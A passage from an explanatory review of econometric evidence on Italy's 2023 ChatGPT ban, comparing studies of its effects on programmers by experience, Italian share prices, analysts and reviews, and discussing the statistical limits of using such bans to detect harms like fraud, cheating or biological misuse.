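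*Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) defines a global effect as the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. For ChatGPT, this total effect is the difference between a world where everyone has access and one where nobody does. Italy's ban changed access for only a small part of the world, so it could not show effects that depend on use everywhere. For example, the fall in questions on Stack Overflow leaves fewer new answers for programmers in every country. Blocking Italians for four weeks would not bring those answers back, and a comparison of Italy with France would miss the loss because programmers in both countries would still lack them.

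The same is true of harms that spread evenly across borders. If ChatGPT had made the world's shared software packages slightly less reliable, programmers in both countries would have lost time to the extra bugs before, during and after the ban. The week constants would absorb that loss, so the estimate would not include it.

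## Do beginners and experts respond differently?

ChatGPT may have helped some Italian programmers and held back others, and even a correct average for the whole group would not show this. Both GitHub teams therefore repeated their analysis separately for users with different amounts of experience, and they reached opposite conclusions about beginners.

Kreitmeir and Raschky split their sample by the year people opened their GitHub accounts. They call the 18,710 accounts opened in 2017 or later "less experienced" and the 17,648 older accounts "experienced". The table gives the estimated effect of the ban in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

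| Outcome on a given day | Less experienced | Their average | Experienced | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any output | +1.93 (1.07) | 23.4% | −0.79 (1.07) | 22.9% |
| Share of pull requests merged | +1.18 (0.35) | 2.6% | −0.34 (0.52) | 4.7% |
| Closed an issue | −0.17 (0.23) | 0.9% | −0.77 (0.39) | 2.0% |

For less experienced users, output rose by 8% of its average and the merged share by 46%. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that ChatGPT had been reducing the quantity and quality of these users' work. Experienced users closed fewer issues, so the researchers also conclude that this group lost some help with routine tasks.

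Bonabi and colleagues also split users by account age, but into three groups: the newest quarter (novices), the middle half (intermediate users) and the oldest quarter (advanced users). Every row except the third shows how Italians changed from their own level before the ban, relative to the control countries.

| Change | Novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity during the ban | −15.2% | −5.0% | +0.4% |
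| Productivity after the ban | −8.5% | −0.9% | +7.1% |
| Productivity when access returned | +7.9% | +4.3% | +6.7% |
| New languages during the ban | +4.8% | −15.2% | −10.9% |
| Knowledge sharing after the ban | −5.0% | +22.3% | +3.0% |

Bonabi and colleagues conclude that novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, and that intermediate users gained in learning and in helping others. The third row, derived from their published ratios, fits the conclusion about novices less well. When ChatGPT came back, novices and advanced users had almost the same gains in output, but novices should have gained far more if they had depended on it far more.

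### What does the age of an account say about skill?

A programmer with twenty years at a bank may have opened a GitHub account in 2022, and a student who opened one in 2015 may have written little code since. If such mismatches between account age and experience are random, they make the estimated effects for the two groups more similar. Suppose losing the chatbot reduces real beginners' output by 20% and doesn't affect experts' output. If a fifth of each group is misclassified, the estimates will be −16% and −4%, a difference of 12 points instead of 20.

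Account age can also reflect things other than skill. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, old accounts were no more likely than new ones to produce something on a given day, but they were nearly three times as likely to comment on other people's work. New accounts probably include more students, whose work follows the academic calendar.

Differences like these can create a gap between beginners and experts even if experience doesn't change the ban's effect. Suppose the ban reduces everyone's output on web projects by 10% and doesn't affect other projects. If web projects make up 80% of beginners' work and 30% of experts' work, beginners' output falls by 8% and experts' by 3%. Bearth, van 't Hoff and Johansen (2026), in *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences*, propose estimating each group's effect as if both had the same mix of characteristics such as project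 type. If the two groups were the same size, that mix would be 55% web projects, and the estimated effect would be a 5.5% fall for both.

The two teams define experience differently, but this does not explain their disagreement. The newer half of Bonabi and colleagues' sample, which is roughly comparable to Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group, contains the novices and the newer half of the intermediate users. If these groups normally produce equal amounts, the newer intermediates' output would have to rise by 15% just to cancel the novices' loss. The older intermediates' output would then have to fall by 25% to give the published 5% drop for intermediates as a whole. From the newest accounts to the oldest, the effects would be −15%, +15%, −25% and zero, which would be very hard to explain.

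### A significant effect in only one group

A statistically significant estimate for novices but not for experts doesn't show that a ban affected only novices. Suppose the estimate is −2 for novices and −1 for experts, each with a standard error of 1. Only the novices' estimate is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the two estimates is 1, with a standard error of 1.4, which is not good evidence that the groups differ.

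Bonabi and colleagues make this mistake with programming languages. The number of new languages fell by 15.2% among intermediate users, which is statistically significant, and by 10.9% among advanced users, which is not. The drops are similar in size, but the estimate for advanced users is less precise because it uses 12,375 observations instead of 30,268. Yet Bonabi and colleagues conclude that only intermediate users benefited, and they examine only this group when they break the drop down by type of language. They find drops of 31% for web development, 50% for systems programming and 65% for specialised languages, and warn that the counts behind these percentages are small. They do not show that other users responded differently.

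To test whether two groups differ, a researcher should estimate the difference and its uncertainty directly. If the groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For output in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, the difference is 1.93 − (−0.79) = 2.72 points, and its standard error is √(1.07² + 1.07²) = 1.51. The t-statistic is therefore 1.8, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The next table shows the same calculation for all three outcomes, including results from the regression without separate time trends for Italy and the control countries.

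| Less experienced minus experienced | Difference with trends | t | Difference without trends | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any output | +2.72 | 1.8 | +1.25 | 1.5 |
| Share of pull requests merged | +1.52 | 2.4 | +0.82 | 2.7 |
| Closed an issue | +0.60 | 1.3 | +0.70 | 2.9 |

The merged share is the only outcome on which the groups clearly differ in both versions. The evidence that beginners' output responded differently is weak, and whether the groups differ on issues depends on the trends.

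Bonabi and colleagues tested for differences among their three groups and found a p-value of 0.032 for productivity during the ban. Comparing only novices with advanced users gives a clearer result. The ratio of their effects is 0.848 ÷ 1.004 = 0.845, so novices did about 16% worse than advanced users, with each group measured against its counterparts abroad (95% interval 5% to 25%).

For productivity after the ban, the published p-value is 0.394, which does not support the claim that novices suffered a more lasting disruption than others. That value is surprisingly high, because comparing novices with advanced users using the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.03. Bonabi and colleagues do not explain how they ran their test, so it is unclear which number to trust.

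### Subtracting one group's estimate from another's

Economists call the difference between two difference-in-differences estimates a triple difference. It can remove the effects of some of the national shocks that make Italy's ban hard to study. Suppose a strike reduces every Italian programmer's output by 2 commits, an exam week lowers output by 1 commit for people with new accounts in both countries, and the ban lowers output by 1 commit only for Italians with new accounts.

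| Change in commits per person | New accounts | Old accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | −4 | −2 |
| France | −1 | 0 |
| Italy minus France | −3 | −2 |

An ordinary comparison of new accounts gives −3, three times the true effect, because it includes the strike. The triple difference is −3 − (−2) = −1, which is correct. The strike cancels because it affected both groups of Italians equally, and the exam week cancels because it affected new accounts equally in both countries.

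In a regression, a researcher would add a constant for each country in each week and one for each experience group in each week:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γ(country, t) + λ(group, t) + β(Dᵢₜ × Newᵢ) + εᵢₜ

Here Newᵢ equals 1 for new accounts. The constants for Italy in the ban weeks absorb the ban's effect on old accounts, but β can still measure how much larger or smaller the effect was on new ones.

Parallel trends no longer has to hold. A different assumption takes its place, which Caron (2025), in *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, calls "parallel gaps". Writing ΔY(0) for the change in output that would have happened without a ban, it is

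E[ΔY(0) | Italy, new] − E[ΔY(0) | Italy, old] = E[ΔY(0) | France, new] − E[ΔY(0) | France, old]

The triple difference assumes that, without the ban, the gap between new and old accounts would have changed by the same amount in both countries. Liu (2026) explains in *Matched Triple-Differences* that new and old accounts may each break parallel trends, provided they do so by the same amount. A shock specific to Italian beginners still biases the result. If Italian universities set a deadline in early April and French ones did not, the deadline's effect would remain in β. Subtracting the change in old accounts can also make an estimate worse. If trends are parallel for new accounts but a software conference keeps experienced Italians busy, an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate for new accounts is correct and the triple difference is not.

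The triple difference is useful for interpreting the change in merged pull requests. A dip among less experienced Italians in the week before the ban could have produced about half of their apparent rise when the ban began. Experienced Italians had a similar dip, so the triple difference removes nearly all of it. The table gives the difference between the groups for the ban and for Kreitmeir and Raschky's two placebo periods, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets.

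| Less experienced minus experienced | One week early, 2023 | Actual ban | Easter 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output | −0.35 (1.39) | +2.72 (1.51) | +0.80 (2.25) |
| Share of pull requests merged | +0.15 (0.59) | +1.52 (0.63) | +0.31 (0.94) |

Merges did not rise among experienced users, although a recovery from a national dip should have raised their merges too. The change therefore seems specific to newer Italian accounts. Easter could still be the cause, because the estimate for 2022 is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in 2023.

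A triple difference shows how much more or less the ban affected beginners than experienced users, but not the size of the effect on beginners. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) describes the standard design, in which people are treated only if they meet two conditions, such as living in a certain state and being a woman. The policy does not apply to men in that state, so changes in their outcomes show the local shock. Italy's ban had no such group, because experienced programmers lost ChatGPT too. If the ban reduced beginners' output by 15% and experienced users' output by 5%, the triple difference would be about 10 percentage points.

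Effects that pass from one group to the other cause a similar problem. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, studied tax credits for certain industries in the ports of Campania, in southern Italy. Employment rose by 6.8% in the firms that could claim the credits and by 3.8% in local firms that could not. Subtracting one from the other would leave only 3 percentage points. During the ChatGPT ban, beginners may have taken their questions to experienced colleagues, who then had less time for their own code. Subtracting the colleagues' loss would make the beginners' loss look smaller than it was.

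Even an accurate triple-difference estimate does not prove that experience caused the difference. Caron shows this using American laws that made health insurers cover childbirth. In the usual estimate, employers appeared to recover the cost by paying less to the workers most likely to use the benefit. The evidence weakened once she adjusted for other differences between those workers and the comparison group. For Italy, an evaluator would at least want to compare new and old accounts that work in the same languages, on projects of similar size.

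### Why do the results for beginners conflict?

Bonabi and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the fact that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied only four days of the ban. In principle, beginners could have produced more at first and fallen behind later. Kreitmeir and Raschky's estimates for less experienced users peaked on the second working day and then shrank. But Bonabi and colleagues find that output fell 8.7% across all users in the first week alone. If the newer half of accounts had produced 8% more that week, the older half would have had to produce about 25% less. Neither study found a drop near that size among experienced users.

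The way each team measured output is a more promising explanation. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted days without activity, while Bonabi and colleagues' data probably leave out weeks in which an account did nothing. A beginner might make 10 commits every second week before the ban and none in between, then keep doing so during the ban but also make 2 commits in each week between. Their average would rise from 5 commits a week to 6 if the empty weeks count, and fall from 10 to 6 if they don't. The first team would therefore report an improvement and the second a decline. This would fit both results, but nobody has tested it on the actual accounts.

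Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners wrong answers they could not recognise, so beginners worked better without it. The free version did make many mistakes in 2023, and beginners are less likely to spot them. However, the merged share can rise just because people merge more often, and the share of days on which less experienced users merged anything rose by the same 1.18 points. GitHub's log also records a merge under the account of the person who carries it out, and that person may not have written the code. A measure based on the pull requests that people opened themselves rose by only 0.37 points, with a standard error of 0.24.

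Beginners may also have spent more time programming. The average time between a less experienced user's first and last action of the day rose by about 8 minutes, or 16%. Part of this increase comes from more people being active, since inactive days count as zero. But if beginners needed longer to solve problems without the chatbot, they could have been active on more days while getting less done per hour.

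The extra activity could also mean that ChatGPT had been a distraction. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention this possibility but point out that it does not explain why only less experienced users would benefit from losing it. Beginners may have played with it more, but GitHub data cannot confirm this because they cover the code people upload, not the time they spend chatting.

Bonabi and colleagues think that novices had come to depend on ChatGPT or lacked the skill to manage without it. Either could explain a large drop, but neither easily explains why output stayed low after access returned, since novices could have started using the tool again. Some may have abandoned projects during the ban. Italian novices' activity may also have been on a different trend from that of novices abroad before the ban, for instance because of when university courses began. The study's published check for earlier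 differences covers all users together, so it cannot rule this out.

On balance, the drop in novices' output has the better statistical support, because the test of a difference between groups confirms it, but its size is harder to believe.

### A larger effect, or more people affected?

Neither study knows who used ChatGPT, so a larger average effect in one group may mean only that more of its members lost access. In this invented example, losing the chatbot reduces every user's output by 20%, whatever their experience:

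| | Beginners | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot before the ban | 50% | 40% |
| Share of those users who got around the ban | 20% | 75% |
| Share of the group that lost access | 40% | 10% |
| Effect on each person who lost access | −20% | −20% |
| Average effect on the group | −8% | −2% |

The ban appears to harm beginners four times as much as experts because most experts got around it. Losing access could even harm experts more. If 10% of experts and 40% of beginners lost access, and this lowered their outcomes by 30% and 12% respectively, the average effects would be −3% for experts and −4.8% for beginners, so beginners would still appear to suffer more.

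Kreitmeir and Raschky considered whether experienced users were better at getting around the ban. They doubt it, because experienced users closed fewer issues and did less work in shared projects. But those results show only that some experienced users lost access, and the share who did could still be smaller than among less experienced users. The same problem affects their conclusion about faulty answers. ChatGPT could have been equally harmful to everyone who used it but had no visible effect on experienced programmers because few of them used it.

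The novices' estimated 15.2% drop in output seems too large. In a field experiment, GitHub Copilot raised developers' output by 26% on average, and developers who lost a tool that useful would produce 21% less. For novices as a group to produce 15.2% less, those who lost access would have to account for almost three quarters of the group's output. Even if the tool raised novices' output by 40%, the share would have to be more than half. Shares that high are hard to believe four months after ChatGPT's launch, when VPNs and Bing's chatbot were easy to find. A drop of about 8%, the smallest in the 95% interval, is more plausible.

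Beginners and experts can differ in how readily they adopt a tool, in ways that are hard to guess. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Junior engineers were less likely than mid-level engineers to try Copilot CLI, and senior engineers were more likely. If a regulator had blocked Copilot CLI, average output might have fallen more among senior engineers, even if the tool had helped the typical junior user just as much as the typical senior user.

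### What have experiments found?

Recent studies disagree on who benefits most, partly because they measure different things. For *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), 48 programmers rated 26 aspects of their work with and without AI between June and September 2026. Those with less than five years' experience rated working with AI only 0.10 points lower than working without it, while those with more experience rated it 0.64 points lower. The difference between the groups was 0.54 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.95. But these ratings are people's opinions of their work, and someone can enjoy programming less with AI while producing more.

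*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with 60 students in which AI changed a measure of mental engagement by similar amounts in undergraduates and graduate students. The study had little statistical power to detect a difference between the two groups, which had similar levels of experience.

The trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used a simulated coin flip to decide whether developers could use AI on each task. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the tools made them 19% slower, although they believed they had become more productive. The trial included only experienced developers, so it cannot show whether beginners would have done better with the same tools.

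The strongest evidence that beginners gain more comes from earlier tools that completed code as the programmer typed. Cui and colleagues ran the randomised field trial of Copilot that found a 26% average gain. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that it covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Most of the gains went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls this trial the largest peer-reviewed field experiment. Less experienced participants also gained more in Peng and colleagues' earlier online experiment, which used a single task.

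This pattern matches the one Bonabi and colleagues found in Italy, where productivity fell most among novices and did not fall among advanced users. The match makes their result more credible. But it does not refute Kreitmeir and Raschky, who argue that Copilot is safer for beginners because it completes code in a project they are already working on. ChatGPT in 2023 could write a whole program from a vague request, and a beginner might not have been able to tell whether the program was right.

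Current coding agents can edit a whole project, run the program and correct some of their own errors. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that the best systems' score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 2% in October 2023 to 78% in April 2026. Beginners may no longer often get wrong answers they cannot fix, as they did in 2023, so Italy's results are weak evidence about who gains from AI now.

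Experience may matter differently with agents. One Microsoft developer in the study of Claude Code and Copilot CLI thought agents suited senior programmers, who can divide work into small pieces and check the results, and doubted that junior programmers could use them as effectively. Dependence may also be a bigger concern when an agent does most of the work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. If that holds outside an experiment, a beginner could gain more from an agent than Italians gained from ChatGPT and still be less able to work without it.

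Account age will also become a poorer guide to that ability. In April 2023, anyone with a five-year-old account had probably learned to program without AI, but by late 2026, someone with an equally old account may have used an AI assistant from the start. Evaluators of a new ban should therefore ask people how long they have been programming and how much of that time was without AI.

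## What can a ban reveal beyond programming, including harm?

Italy's ban cut off financial analysts, students and hotel guests from ChatGPT, as well as programmers, and researchers have looked for its effects in share prices, forecasts and online reviews. These studies mostly measure what people gained from using ChatGPT. Safety evaluators also want to know whether a ban prevented any harm, which is much harder to detect.

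### Did Italian companies lose value?

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied share prices from 31 March to 28 April 2023. They matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size and profitability, in the same industries, from the United Kingdom and the rest of the European Union. They did not know which firms used ChatGPT, so they measured exposure by industry, using earlier ratings of how many of each industry's tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. Firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services counted as highly exposed. They left out banks and insurers because Europe's financial markets were unstable that spring.

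Their main estimate is that the ban lowered the value of highly exposed Italian firms by 8.7%, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. To show where this number comes from, the table gives each group's return relative to less exposed firms outside Italy, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Less exposed firms | Highly exposed firms | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +2.7% | −1.3% | −4.0 points |
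| Rest of the EU and UK | 0 | +4.7% | +4.7 points |

The estimate is the difference between the two gaps, −4.0 − 4.7 = −8.7 points, so more than half of it comes from exposed firms abroad doing well. WashU's summary of the study (2023) describes the 8.7% as a loss compared with similar European stocks, but in the table that loss is 6.0 points (−1.3 − 4.7).

Two other measures of exposure gave similar results. The estimate was −6.8% for firms whose shareholders lived in countries with many Google searches for ChatGPT and AI, and −8.7% for firms that often mentioned AI in calls with investors.

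### Comparing firms inside one country

Bertomeu and colleagues also compared exposed and less exposed firms within Italy. The exposed firms did 1.5% worse over the first three days and 5.5% worse over the whole ban. If R(0) is a firm's return without a ban, this comparison assumes that

E[R(0) | Italy, exposed] = E[R(0) | Italy, less exposed]

The comparison now assumes that, without the ban, the share prices of software companies and furniture makers in the same country would have moved together, rather than those of Italian and foreign firms. An Italian budget crisis that lowered all share prices equally would no longer bias the estimate, but a worldwide boom in technology shares would. There probably was such a boom, because outside Italy, exposed firms' shares outperformed other firms' by 4.7% in those weeks.

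The main estimate uses both comparisons at once, which removes the effect of a boom that lifted exposed firms equally everywhere. This is a triple difference, since a return is already a change over time. It assumes that, without the ban, the gap in returns between exposed and less exposed firms would have been the same in Italy as abroad. News about a single large company could break that assumption, because the regression gives more valuable firms more weight. For example, Telecom Italia, which is in the information sector, was considering bids for its network that spring.

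Less exposed firms lost ChatGPT too, so if shares in exposed firms did 8 points worse, it could mean that they fell 10% and the others fell 2%. It could also mean that they fell 4% and the others rose 4% because the ban held back their rivals. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban protected established companies, and find newer and smaller firms did about 7% worse than older and larger ones. But we would also expect no significant market-wide change if the ban hardly affected share prices.

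Their placebo test is less reassuring than they suggest. In August 2022, the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt, which had nothing to do with chatbots. Italian firms in exposed industries did not fall significantly further than others, but firms that often mentioned AI did 9.6% better than other firms within a few days, relative to the same gap abroad. Ordinary news can apparently move this measure as much as the ban supposedly did.

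### Prices record what investors expect

A share price depends on the profits investors expect for years ahead. Its fall after a ban is therefore roughly the value the firm would lose if the ban were permanent, multiplied by the probability investors assign to that. A 5% fall could reflect a 10% loss with a probability of one half, or a 50% loss with a probability of one tenth.

Four weeks without ChatGPT could not by themselves justify a fall of 8.7%. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks lowers its value by only about 0.5%. Either investors feared a much longer restriction, or the shares fell for another reason.

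If investors did fear a long ban, prices should have recovered when ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the next two months. They suggest investors still worried about how Italy would regulate AI. That is possible, but the study still lacks the kind of reversal that was the best evidence in Bonabi and colleagues' programming study, where output rose again once access returned.

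Share prices are also a poor measure of whether a ban was good policy. According to the working paper, market values leave out much of what matters to consumers and workers. A company that profited from a harmful use of ChatGPT would also have lost value when the ban stopped that use. In WashU's summary, Bertomeu nonetheless calls the results a demonstration of what can go wrong when regulators skip cost-benefit analysis.

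### Analysts and hotel guests

The results for financial analysts are more useful to an evaluator. Bertomeu and colleagues identified 177 analysts who covered 112 Italian firms and located them by the country codes of their office phone numbers. They compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same firm in the same month, so news about the firm affected both groups. During the ban, the chance that the Italian group issued any forecast for a firm fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to the foreign group (standard error 5.0). Local holidays could explain part of this, and repeating the comparison for April 2022 would help show how much.

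The latest version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), appeared in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*. Its abstract focuses on analysts and trading and does not mention the fall in share prices. It adds that Italian analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban, and that AI-detection software found less AI use in their reports. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing.

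Neither GitHub study could show whether people in Italy stopped using AI, or whether the heaviest users reacted most. AI-detection software makes mistakes, but if its error rates stay constant, they make a real drop look smaller and cannot create a false one. If the software catches 80% of AI-written reports and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a true fall of 10 percentage points appears as a fall of 7.

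The evidence on investors is harder to believe. The 2023 paper reports that the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell a share, widened by about 3% of the share price, although the average spread in the sample was only 1.6%. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that investors without ChatGPT found it harder to process information. But the spread widened by 2.5% even for firms with many foreign shareholders, who mostly kept access, compared with 3.5% for other firms. Something else about Italian trading, or the data on it, may have changed that month.

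Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. They conclude that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews people wrote on desktop devices. However, a hotel's location doesn't reliably show whether its reviewers had access, because a German guest who reviewed a Rome hotel from home could still use the chatbot. An evaluator also could not tell from the number of reviews whether the ban had prevented honest reviews or fake ones.

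### Countries that never had access

OpenAI launched ChatGPT without officially offering it in Russia or China. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses this to study the programming site Stack Overflow. It compares the site's weekly posts with those on its Russian-language version and on Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site. It also uses two mathematics sites as controls, because the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at advanced mathematics.

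Over the six months after ChatGPT's launch, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the comparison sites. By the end of April 2023, the drop had reached about 25%. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, but they then fell to 40,000 in half a year. The relative decline remained after adding a separate trend for each site.

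This study measures the effect of gaining a model instead of losing one. Italy's ban gives researchers two sudden changes to look for, its start and its end, but people adopt a model gradually after a launch. Stack Overflow's steady decline began about eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so a four-week study would have missed it. Gradual effects take longer to detect and are easier to confuse with drift from other causes.

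A restriction that lasts for months can reveal slow effects, but it also gives other events more time to interfere. For example, Russia invaded Ukraine during the period before the launch, and the invasion visibly affected the number of posts. The restriction in Russia and China is also less like a natural experiment than Italy's ban, because those two countries differ from others in lasting ways that affect what programmers do online.

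Controls like these also stop being useful as people find other ways to get similar models. Some Russian and Chinese users reached ChatGPT through VPNs, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. If ChatGPT reduced posts on the control sites by 5%, a true fall of 20% on Stack Overflow would appear as 16% (1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.95). They ended the comparison in May 2023. After that, good models became available in Russia and China, and models got better at mathematics, so none of the control sites could still show how much people would post without AI.

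### Which harms could a ban reveal?

If a model causes harm, some of that harm should stop when people lose access. An evaluator can detect the change only under four conditions. The harm must be local, so that blocking people in Italy changes what happens in Italy. It must appear quickly enough to change during the ban. It must be common enough for the change to stand out from normal variation. Italy and the comparison country must each record it in the same way throughout. The table gives a rough judgement for six harms.

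| Harm | Local? | Quick? | Common? | Recorded the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Partly | Usually | Yes | Partly |
| Self-harm | Mostly | Sometimes | Injuries more than deaths | Partly |
| Cheating at school | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Sexual deepfakes | Partly | Yes | Uncertain | Rarely |
| Cyberattacks | Rarely | Sometimes | Mostly minor ones | Rarely |
| Biological misuse | No | No | No | No cases to compare |

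Fraud is common, but swindlers in other countries can keep using the model to write to Italian victims. Police usually know where the victim lives but often don't know where the swindler is. A study that counted Italian victims would therefore miss much of the effect of blocking Italian swindlers, because some of their victims live abroad.

Self-harm is easier to locate because the person hurt is the chatbot's user. A dangerous answer during a crisis could lead to injury within hours, while growing dependence might take months to cause harm. A ban would reveal only the net effect. If it prevented 50 injuries among people the chatbot would have encouraged to hurt themselves, and caused 50 among people who had relied on it for comfort, the total would not change.

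Cheating meets the first three conditions best. A 2026 survey by the education site Skuola.net, reported by 9colonne, found that three in four Italian students in their final school year used chatbots to study, and almost half relied on them every day. Schools record only the cheating they catch, but an evaluator could compare homework marks with marks from supervised exams. If homework marks fell during a ban and exam marks did not, the chatbot had probably been doing some of the homework.

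The damage to learning takes longer to appear. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for 30 months, comparing students who started using AI at different times. Using AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered monthly exam scores by 20% within six months. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to emerge. Students who take up AI may differ from those who don't, so these estimates depend on their own assumptions. If the estimated timing is right, a four-week ban would reveal the homework gains but miss most of the harm to learning.

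Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images of real people. The harm may be local, as when the offender and the victim attend the same school, but blocking one chatbot leaves specialised image apps available. ChatGPT could not make images in April 2023. Police figures also depend on whether a country treats such images as a crime and whether victims report them.

A ban in Italy does not stop a hacker in Brazil from attacking an Italian company. Companies may also discover a break-in months after it happened, so an attack during the ban could enter the records after the ban had ended.

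Countries can record different shares of cases without biasing the comparison, but only if those shares stay constant. If Italy always records half of its cases and France nine tenths, the percentage changes are still comparable. But publicity about a ban may lead more people to report what happened to them. Suppose the ban reduces the true number of Italian cases from 1,000 to 980, while the share reported rises from 50% to 52%. Recorded cases then rise from 500 to about 510, so the ban appears to have increased harm.

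Evasion of a ban is a bigger problem when measuring harm than when measuring programming. Someone who makes a living from fraud has a stronger reason to set up a VPN than someone who occasionally asks for help with a spreadsheet. The ban may therefore stop casual misuse but not the offenders evaluators worry about most, so the estimate would understate how much the model helps them.

### Why a null result says little

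Suppose a harm affects one in 10,000 of Italy's 59 million people each month, or 5,900 cases. Suppose also that a fifth of these cases involve people who use the chatbot, and that banning it prevents one in ten of those. The ban would then prevent 118 cases a month, or 2% of the total.

Even if nothing changed, the monthly count would vary by chance. For independent events, its standard deviation is about the square root of the average, √5,900 ≈ 77 cases. National rates also rise and fall with the weather, holidays, the economy and other factors. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3%, it amounts to 177 cases. The combined standard deviation is √(77² + 177²) ≈ 193 cases, well above the 118 that the ban prevents.

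An evaluator who tested for this effect at the 5% level would have only about a 9% chance of finding it. This assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how many cases to expect without the ban. If the prediction came from one control country of the same size, with the same amount of variation, the chance would fall to about 7%. A more common harm would hardly help:

| Cases a month | Cases prevented (2%) | Chance variation | National variation (3%) | Chance of a significant result |
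|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 5,900 | 118 | 77 | 177 | 9% |
| 590,000 | 11,800 | 768 | 17,700 | 10% |

With 59 cases, the test is no more likely to find an effect than if there were none. With 590,000, chance hardly matters, but a 2% effect is still smaller than the usual national variation of 3%. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on the 5,900 cases, the ban would have to prevent about 540 of them, or 9%.

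A longer ban makes the effect easier to detect only if the national variation averages out over time. Over a year, the ban would prevent about 1,400 cases. If national rates vary independently from month to month, the chance of detecting that reduction rises to about 56%. If the rate can stay 3% too high or too low for the whole year, the chance is still only 10%.

A study with 5,900 monthly cases could find no significant change even if the model was causing 118 injuries a month. Its 95% interval would extend about 378 cases, or 6%, on either side of the estimate. Even if the study estimated zero effect, it could not rule out a harm three times as large as the real one.

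A significant result would also be misleading. The estimate would have to exceed 378 cases to be significant, so it would be at least three times the true effect. About one in twenty significant results would have the wrong sign, suggesting that the ban had caused harm.

A null result can be informative when its interval is narrow compared with the effects that matter. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in the number of posts asking for information on Reddit, and its interval excludes any decline larger than 3.4%. Earlier studies of various online communities had reported declines of 8% to 25%, which this result rules out for Reddit. A study of injuries or deaths might need a narrower interval, because effects far smaller than 3.4% could matter to an evaluator.

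A ban can't be used to measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred. The count is zero in both countries before and during the ban, so the difference-in-differences estimate is zero however large the risk is. Suppose that Italians' use of a model created a 1% chance of a disaster each year. A four-week ban would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing one, so the number of disasters in Italy would almost certainly be the same with or without the ban.

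Waiting longer gives little reassurance about catastrophic risk. ChatGPT has been public for 48 months. If the risk of a catastrophe had been constant, 48 months without one would rule out, at the 95% level, only a risk above about 6% a month. Models have also become much more capable, so the early months are poor evidence about the risk from current models.

### What can a randomised trial see?

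Researchers do not have to wait for a disaster to study the steps that lead to one. For a deliberate attack, a rough formula is

expected attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt would succeed × chance that nobody stops it

A ban could in principle measure the change in the whole product, but only if attacks were frequent. A randomised trial can measure a model's effect on the second term by using harmless tasks that require similar skills.

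Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to chatbots and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups worked on laboratory tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

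Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone does not rule out that chatbots more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

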